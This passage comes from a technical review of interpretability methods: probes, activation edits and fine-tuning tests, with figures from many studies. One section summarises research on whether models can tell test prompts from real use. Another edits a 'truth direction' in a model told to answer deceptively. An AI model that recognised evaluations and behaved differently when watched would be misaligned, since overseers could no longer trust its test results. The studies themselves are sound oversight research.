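Gekhman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. They kept the people and products in the training questions separate from those in the test, and they trained classifiers on the text of the same labelled answers. Given one right and one wrong answer to each test question, these classifiers scored 49% to 51%, compared with 64% for the probe. The probe's training data therefore didn't supply the facts. The result is also evidence against the probe having relied on differences in wording. Such differences were possible because the right answers in the training data were the models' default answers,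 whereas the wrong ones were sampled with extra randomness.

However, those classifiers had no access to the model's output probabilities. A fair comparison would train a classifier on the same 4,000 answers to combine all three external scores, perhaps with the probability of each token. This classifier could only narrow the gap, but the study does not show by how much.

Some evidence on this comes from a simpler task, in which the model's output needs hardly any training to compete with a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a list of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time and so scored 50%, but a linear probe reached an AUROC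 of 0.964 on argument structures absent from its training data.

The model's output also distinguished valid from invalid conclusions, although its answers did not. Villuri and colleagues calculated

m = (score for YES) − (score for NO),

where the scores are the ones the model turns into probabilities for its next token. Without any training, m had an AUROC of 0.887. To see how this is possible, suppose m is about 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. Both are above zero, so the model always answers YES, but subtracting 5 from m would make every answer right. Villuri and colleagues fitted one such correction on other argument structures, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

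For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for m. The model's written answers were right only 84.8% of the time, partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted cut-off to m gave the right answer 94.2% of the time.

Anyone who compared the probe only with the models' answers would have concluded that the models had a great deal of hidden knowledge, but most of it was visible in the output scores. A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves K unchanged. It could explain gaps in studies that compare a probe with a model's accuracy.

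Some of Villuri and colleagues' results favour the probe. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position, choosing wrong positions that looked just like the right ones. On short paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for m. On long paths, both were close to chance (0.58 and 0.54), which suggests that the model had not worked out the position.

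### Spotting a wrong answer

Outside such controlled tasks, researchers usually let a model write freely and then train a probe to predict whether its answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the choice of token matters a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most earlier probes would have read the activations at the end of the text. Orgad and colleagues read them at "Hartford", the part that makes the answer right or wrong. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors on three of their ten data sets:

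| Model and questions | Best output score | Probe, end of question | Probe, end of reply | Probe, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

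The probe at the end of the question does surprisingly well. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so the probe must be predicting whether the model will get this sort of question right. The improvement at the answer token is better evidence that the representations contain information about the answer itself, though for Llama on trivia the probe there is only 0.04 above the best output score.

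Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other data sets. They scored transfer generously, counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case a probe had found the right direction with the sign reversed. Most results were above 0.5. But the probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the best output score, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several representations of truthfulness, each tied to a kind of task. Alternatively, each probe may have partly learned what makes questions in its own data set hard.

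Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. One large gain was on questions where Mistral gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Choosing the most common answer fails on these questions by definition, so even a mediocre scorer would do better. Still, the gain shows that the probe could sometimes find a right answer among many copies of a wrong one.

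Two later studies suggest that much of what these probes detect is available without the model's own activations. Villuri and colleagues found that in this setting, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer text transferred to new data at least as well as the probes did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on a different model's activations. The model's own activations had a clear advantage only on factual questions where the models disagreed, and it was about 5%. They had no advantage on mathematics questions, even where the models disagreed. If another model's activations predict the errors almost as well, the probe is mostly detecting something about the question or answer that any capable reader could notice.

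### Recall without truth

A probe trained to detect correct answers might instead detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Barack Obama and Chicago. The two names often appear together, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This answer is wrong, but it comes from the same strong association that would give the right answer to where he studied. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and guesses a city.

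Cheang and colleagues separated these two kinds of error by intervention. They stopped the model from passing information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well several signals distinguished each kind from correct answers, as AUROCs:

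| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe, subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe, attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Counting page views works nearly as well as a probe on unassociated errors, without using the model. Every signal does much worse on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the output is true.

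The word "mainly" is accurate because 0.69 is still well above the 0.49 obtained from the answer's probability. The 0.69 may also be an underestimate, since each probe had only 2,000 training examples for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Associated errors are also defined as errors that depend heavily on the subject, which makes them resemble correct answers from the start. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the results on attention, but they found the same overlap in parts of the network that they hadn't used to sort the errors.

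Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. An error detector built on such a probe would therefore be least reliable on the well-known subjects that people are most likely to ask about.

Gekhman and colleagues' measure avoids part of this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so the fame of the subject can't help a probe rank them. But a probe could still do well by responding to how strongly each answer is associated with the subject. Such a probe would wrongly rank "Chicago" above "Honolulu" as Obama's birthplace, but it would get many other questions right.

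### Probes ahead of the output during training

Researchers can also look for a gap between activations and answers while a model is still learning. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Billa saved up to 256 checkpoints (copies of the model from successive stages of training) and counted a task as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. At the middle difficulty level, the smallest model acquired copying after 700 training steps and multiplication after 6,900.

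At checkpoints where a model couldn't yet do a task, a linear probe on its final layer could already extract the correct next character. Apart from a rescaling, the model's own output step is also a linear function of the final layer, but it uses the same weights for all eight tasks, whereas Billa fitted a separate probe to each. The result therefore suggests that the model appeared to have a capability before it could show it because its activations already separated the right characters while its output weights were still unsuited to extracting them.

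Accuracy also understates how much information the model's output contains. Billa found that the probability of the correct answer crossed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. Billa cautions against treating that earlier crossing as the arrival of the capability, because accuracy was then typically between 0% and 15%. Billa also calls the 50% threshold a practical choice. Still, a probe that improves before accuracy does may not improve before the output probabilities do. The probe experiments were also small, with 160 training examples and 40 test examples for each task.

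Billa tracked a second signal that needs no labelled answers, the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, measured by singular values. Two equally strong directions give exactly 2. Early in training this number collapsed on every task, to about 2 for modular arithmetic, and then recovered. On the hard tasks the low point always came before the model acquired the task. On easy tasks the model learned too fast for any warning. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the low point for logical deduction came about 49,000 steps before the model acquired the task, but that measurement used only 26 questions. A signal like this can warn that a network is reorganising, but it doesn't identify what the network will be able to do.

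### Telling a test from real use

Some of the most striking gaps concern whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used 400 prompts, half resembling tests and half resembling real use, and asked models which was which. They also trained a probe on the original prompts and applied it to altered versions of prompts it hadn't met. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

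| Prompts | Model's accuracy | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.996 |
| With a request for reasoning in a fixed format | 0.510 | 0.983 |
| With a statement that the AI is being tested | 0.427 | 0.991 |
| With that statement and a warning about retraining | 0.338 | 0.991 |

Nayan and colleagues conclude that the alterations destroy the model's answer but leave its representation intact. The figures are less dramatic given that each of these three alterations, which they call rewrites, only adds text before or after the original prompt. All the words that distinguish a test from real use are still there for the probe to detect.

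The added text also gives the model a reason to change its answer. When the prompt stated that the AI was being tested, accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points on test prompts and fell by 57 points on prompts resembling real use. A model that treats the added sentence as true should call every prompt a test, which is scored as a mistake on the prompts resembling real use. This can't be the only cause, because answering "test" every time would score 50%, and accuracy fell to 33.8%. But the comparison uses accuracy for the model and AUROC for the probe, and Villuri and colleagues' results show how large a gap this difference in metrics alone can produce.

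It is also unclear what the probe that scored 0.996 detected. A simpler difference-of-means probe reached only 0.707 on the same model's original prompts. Tests often have a recognisable format, such as multiple choice, so Nayan and colleagues used another set of 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose vary independently. On these prompts, the simpler probe's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 for ten Gemma models at their best layers, and between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over all layers. Picking the best of several dozen layers raises the score by itself, so this is modest evidence that these models represent a prompt's purpose separately from its format.

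Format also confounded the models' own answers. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.676 at recognising tests among ordinary transcripts, but 0.508 once format was no longer a clue. Across all the models, how well a probe detected tests was unrelated to how well the model itself recognised them, so an evaluator can't substitute one measure for the other.

### Which abilities a request needs

Before a model can use a tool such as a search engine or a booking system, it has to work out what the request calls for. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides this into three yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning beyond looking something up, and whether it changes anything in the world, as booking a flight does. The answers give eight classes of request.

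Choo and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the activations at the last token before the model replies. They tested the probes on 920 new requests and counted a result as correct only if all three answers were right. They also asked each model to classify the same requests, after giving it the definitions and four examples. Finally, they trained classifiers on the text of the 1,600 requests. The table shows the percentage correct, using the best of these text classifiers:

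| Model | Probe | Model's own answer | Text classifier | Share of gap the text classifier closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 68.0 | 86.0 | 69% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 86.0 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 69.5 | 86.0 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 54.4 | 86.0 | 83% |

Choo and colleagues emphasise the gap of 25 to 38 points between the probes and the models' answers. But a classifier that counts short runs of words and letters, with no access to a language model, closes between two-thirds and five-sixths of it. Most of the gap therefore reflects the difference between learning from 1,600 examples and from four. Some labels follow conventions that are easier to learn from examples, such as counting "Find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user plainly means to book one. Choo and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access and don't claim that the models could never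 give the right labels under other prompts.

The remaining 6 to 9 points are better evidence that the activations add something, and a harder test supports this. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one asks about a report whose title, "Current Stock", suggests a need to check live data, but the request already contains the answer, the number of cables the report lists. The probes got 58% to 62% of these requests entirely right, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The study reports the models' own answers only for the ordinary set, so they can't be compared with the probes on these requests.

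Choo and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so it remains open whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

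## Editing the representation to see whether the model uses it

Experimenters train a probe separately, after training the model. As Belinkov points out, they therefore cannot infer from the probe's accuracy whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, they edit the model's activations during a run.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Let h be the activations at one layer for one input, and let w be a direction of length 1, such as a probe's weights after rescaling. There are three common edits:

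- Adding moves h along the direction by a chosen amount α: h′ = h + αw.
- Removing deletes whatever h has along the direction: h′ = h − (h·w)w.
- Swapping gives h the value that a second input's activations, g, have along the direction: h′ = h + (g·w − h·w)w.

Suppose h = (2, 1, 3) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then h·w = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, so removal subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). A probe that reads along w now gets 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. It would get 0 for every other input too, so it can no longer tell any of them apart. The third entry stays the same because w has no component there. With g = (5, 0, 1), the three edits give:

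| Edit | Result | Value along w |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 |
| Add, with α = 2 | (3.2, 2.6, 3) | 4 |
| Remove | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 |
| Swap with g | (2.6, 1.8, 3) | 3 |

Experimenters can also swap all the activations of a component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", storing one component's activations, and inserting them while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where a landmark is.

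Each edit supports a different conclusion:

| Edit | If the output changes as expected | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Later layers can respond to this direction | The direction, layer or strength may be wrong |
| Remove | The output depended on something along this direction | The model may ignore the property, or may have another copy of it |
| Swap | The swapped part can produce the difference between the two inputs | Other parts of the network may carry the difference |

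### Properties that the training task did not need

A network can easily represent something its task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one set of networks, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses.

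Probe accuracy barely differed between the two kinds of training. In a network that averages its activations over the sentence, probes identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. When probes identified whether subjects and objects were singular or plural, the accuracies were also within three points of each other.

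Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on a different objective. When Ravichander and colleagues started a similar network from random word vectors instead, its score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The experiment shows that a probe's success is poor evidence that the task required the property. Because the researchers did not edit the activations, it doesn't show that the networks ignore tense in sentences where tense varies.

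### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) edited BERT's final-layer activations. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label, then used BERT to predict words from the edited activations. Removing directions can do damage whatever they represent, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

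Before any edit, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. These are the results, in per cent except for the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
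| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe identified phrase starts more accurately than grammatical relations, yet removing the information about phrase starts did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085. Comparing individual properties is more convincing than this correlation, because six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well and the probe accuracies have different baselines (always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% for types of name but 11.4% for grammatical relations).

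Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. The random control gives little support for this, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys almost all the information in the representation, whichever dimensions are removed. Removing grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy only five points more than removing as many random directions did. The evidence is much better for parts of speech, where the difference was 44 points with 45 classes and 28 points with 12.

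The finding about phrases is also limited, because in this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why it was right 94% of the time. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. These drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little at that layer when it has to work out a missing word. The researchers suggest that it may also use them in earlier layers.

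### Countries, athletes and animals

Newer studies find similar gaps in larger models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as "Paris is part of France" in four models. They derived a direction for each parent concept, such as France, and measured how often the best-matching direction gave the right parent. They then edited the activations for names such as "Paris" in every layer, subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany. They counted the edit as successful if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

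| Concepts | Llama 3.2 3B, decoded | Llama 3.2 3B, edited | Qwen3 14B, decoded | Qwen3 14B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, decoding worked nearly as well in Qwen3 14B as in the smaller Llama model, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 65% in Llama. Sakata and colleagues take this as a case where a model encodes information without using it much. But they tested only relations that the models could already identify in multiple-choice questions, so Qwen3 14B may be using directions other than the ones they found.

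A low success rate may simply mean that the experimenter is using a poor direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded 56% of the time with the study's own directions, 35% with directions from an ordinary linear classifier, and 16% with simple averages. Random directions of the same length succeeded only 0.14% of the time, so the successful edits did depend on the direction.

The researchers also checked whether an edit changed related facts, which it should not do if it only makes one word more likely. After they changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across places in Llama 3.1 8B, when the new country was on another continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the region should have stayed the same, it did in 85% of cases. The edits therefore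 affect more than a single word. But since the continent changed more often than the country, many edits must have changed the continent directly rather than through the country.

### A perfect probe at every layer

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained on both images and text. In one of them, Chameleon-7B, a linear probe on all the activations distinguished navigation problems from Boolean logic problems with 100% accuracy at every one of the model's 32 layers. The researchers attribute this to vocabulary, since one task is full of words like "left" and "forward" and the other of words like "True" and "and".

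They then removed a single direction, the difference between the model's average vectors for text and for images, from one layer at a time. The effect was largest at layer 5, where navigation accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points and logic accuracy rose by 5.6. The probe's perfect scores did not show which layer mattered. Random directions, scaled to remove the same amount of the activations across the first eight layers, did not have this selective effect.

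The drop is hard to interpret because, in one run, the unedited model did worse than guessing. Each task has two possible answers, but the model was right only 41.2% of the time on navigation and 38.8% on logic. The edit may therefore partly have changed how often the model gave a usable answer. The probe and the edit also concern different things, since identifying which task a text belongs to differs from working out where a route ends.

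Zhang and colleagues addressed the second problem with a probe that used only navigation problems. At layer 5, the probe predicted whether the route ended ahead of the start or behind it with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The corresponding probe in another model, Emu3, reached 90.4%, although the model answered only 12% to 18% of the same problems correctly. The researchers conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. However, that probe worked best at the model's first layer, so it may have relied on the words in the instructions rather than on a position the model had worked out.

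Conversely, a direction can matter to the model even when it predicts the task poorly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction whose removal did the most selective damage identified the task with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. An experimenter who used probes to choose which directions to edit would have skipped it.

### Inside a truth direction

Even when an edit confirms that a probe's direction affects the output, the parts of the activations that best match the direction may not be responsible for the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Bürger and colleagues' truth direction in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively. Removing the whole direction at layer 20 switched its answer between "True" and "False" on 18.1% of statements.

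The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and an activity fᵢ, and contributes about fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's output. They ranked the features by how closely dᵢ matches w, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Removing 16 features at a time changed these shares of answers:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
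|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Best match to the probe | 6.8% |
| Random | 0.7% |

The features that matched the probe best had about a third of the whole direction's effect. With 54 features high in both rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 27%. Part of this advantage arises because the researchers chose these features partly by how sensitive the answer was to them. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller: 12.2% for features high in both rankings and 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking.

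Tiwari and colleagues think the geometric ranking did poorly because it ignores how active a feature is. When they instead selected 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's output, removing those features changed 17.6% of answers. A probe can therefore help locate what the model uses, but its weights alone are not enough. All this evidence comes from one layer of one model.

### Copies that survive removal

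If removing a direction has no effect on the model's answers, the model may be using another copy of the information. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a layer writes the same value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the model reads y from the second copy too, its answers don't change, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use y.

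Jiang tested for such copies by training a second probe after each removal. The networks had four layers and learned tasks such as parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd) and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In a transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy was 100% both before and after the removal. In a network trained on parity that used a different architecture, Mamba, accuracy was 98.7% before and 98.8% after. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe came within two percentage points of the original accuracy.

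Jiang therefore repeated the removal as in amnesic probing, with up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. The table shows how much of the networks' accuracy above chance this cost:

| Task and network | Layer | Directions removed | Accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | Last | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | Last | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Brackets, transformer | First | 32 | 83% | 4% |
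| Brackets, Mamba | Third | 32 | 56% | 3% |

On parity, removing one direction had never reduced performance by more than 4.9%, so that test badly understated how much the networks relied on the information. But the parity results are less surprising than Jiang suggests. Parity is the answer the network has to give, and the last layer feeds directly into the output step. If that step is close to linear, removing everything a linear probe can read from the last layer will almost inevitably destroy the answer. The bracket results are more informative because they come from earlier layers.

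Repeated removal can also miss information. In one Mamba run on parity, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the network still solved the task. Since the output comes from this layer, the answer must have survived in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. In larger pretrained models, Jiang often could not reduce the probe's accuracy to chance even after removing 256 directions.

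Jiang argues that a large drop in accuracy after removing one direction is no better evidence that the network needs it than no drop at all. In the transformer trained on brackets, removing one direction lowered accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. This rules out the claim that the network needs the direction because the depth is available nowhere else. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the network normally reads the depth from this direction, which is closer to what "used" means.

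### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can also change the output as expected by a route that the model doesn't normally take. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies a number. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs, so only the third carries the input's value to the output. When the input is 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we replace their component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from input 5. The two components differ by 4/√2, so the replacement adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, but the third unit is still 1. The edit changed the output through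 the second unit, which is never active in normal runs.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". They looked for a direction that carries the order of the two names, by searching for the one whose swap best shifted the model towards "John". They searched both in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. In the table, 100% would mean that the model no longer preferred the right name on average:

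| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole unimportant layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the unimportant layer had a substantial effect, even though swapping the entire layer had none. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, so swaps can also find representations that the model uses.

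In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider such cases ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and they regard an edit that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

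Wu and colleagues also apply the test to the copying network's third unit, which does carry the signal. Removing the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. However, the swapping formula assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the swap gives 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because what remains of it points the same way. In this small network, the test can't tell the two directions apart under either calculation.

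The whole-layer comparison is therefore the more persuasive part of the GPT-2 experiment. If a layer normally transmits the order of the names, replacing all its activations should have some effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that it might have none if the layer contains two signals that normally cancel each other out, but they think this is unlikely to happen in layer after layer.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of edit push activations outside the range a model normally produces. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two cases are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason.

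### When the evidence supports "used"

To conclude that a model uses a property, an experimenter needs a probe that finds the property in new inputs and an edit to its value that changes the output as the new value implies. Preferably, the change includes a consequence that the edit did not target directly. The edits to Othello boards passed this test.

The experimenter also needs controls for the edit itself. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions should have little effect, and performance on unrelated tasks should drop little. Zhang and colleagues removed their direction from layer 5 of Chameleon-7B and added it back at layer 6, which recovered 8.0 points of accuracy on navigation. Adding random directions instead recovered 6.8 points on average, so the recovery is weak evidence that the model uses their direction. For swaps, the experimenter should also replace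 the whole component and check that the edited activations resemble ones the model produces by itself.

Showing that a model does not use a property is harder. The experimenter has to remove directions until a newly trained probe fails, and then find that the output stays the same. Even then, the result covers only one layer and what that type of probe can read. Elazar and colleagues' result for phrase boundaries meets this standard for BERT's final layer when the word is visible. The results for Qwen3 14B do not meet it, because Sakata and colleagues moved activations along the directions they had found without checking what remained readable elsewhere.

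## Training the model further to see whether the knowledge carries over

Editing a model's activations can show that the model uses a property in the task it already performs, but not whether it would use that property in a new task. A person who can follow an Othello game knows where the discs are, so they can also say which player has more discs along the edge. If a network has learned the board in that sense, a little further training on new examples (fine-tuning) should teach it to answer such questions too.

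### How the inductive bias probe works

A few examples never settle the answers for all other inputs, so every learner fills the gaps according to its own preferences. These preferences are its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether they match a proposed state, such as the position of the discs. Their "inductive bias probe" doesn't read activations, so it isn't a probe in the sense used so far. The steps are:

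1. Choose a function φ that gives the state φ(x) of every input x.
2. Toss a coin for each state to label it 0 or 1, and attach these labels to 100 inputs. Inputs in the same state always get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those 100 examples, and record its answers m(x) on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the copies' answers on pairs of inputs.

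The comparison gives two scores:

R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R is high if inputs in the same state get the same answer, and D is high if inputs in different states get different answers. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are in state A, x₃ and x₄ are in state B, and there are four data sets, one for each way of labelling the two states:

| Label of A | Label of B | m(x₁) | m(x₂) | m(x₃) | m(x₄) |
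|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has two pairs from the same state, which makes eight in all. Only x₁ and x₂ in the second row disagree, so R = 7/8 = 0.875. Each row also has four pairs from different states. Four of these pairs get different answers in the first row, two in the second and none in the others, so D = 6/16 = 0.375.

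A model that had the states exactly right would score R = 1 and D = 0.5, because coin tosses give two states different labels only half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect, so here they would report 2R − 1 = 0.75 and 2D = 0.75. Neither score means much alone, because a model can get a perfect R by always answering 1 and a perfect D by answering at random.

An advantage of this test is that it gives the same result whether the experimenter describes discs as "black" and "white" or as "mine" and "yours", because it depends only on whether two inputs share a state.

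### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. Its average squared error in predicting the next position was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for assuming that the planet stays where it is.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. These quantities are continuous, so the researchers replaced the coin tosses with simple functions of the state. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

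They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet, which should follow Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of them don't contain the distance r. When the predictions came from a simple learner that was given the true state, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information.

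Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. It seems more likely that no short formula fits that function and the search returned a different poor fit each time, though under either explanation the model failed to learn the force law.

This network was small and had been trained only on orbits, but Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other values were also poor. The test covered five solar systems and used prompts instead of fine-tuning, and it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

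### Ellipses instead of forces

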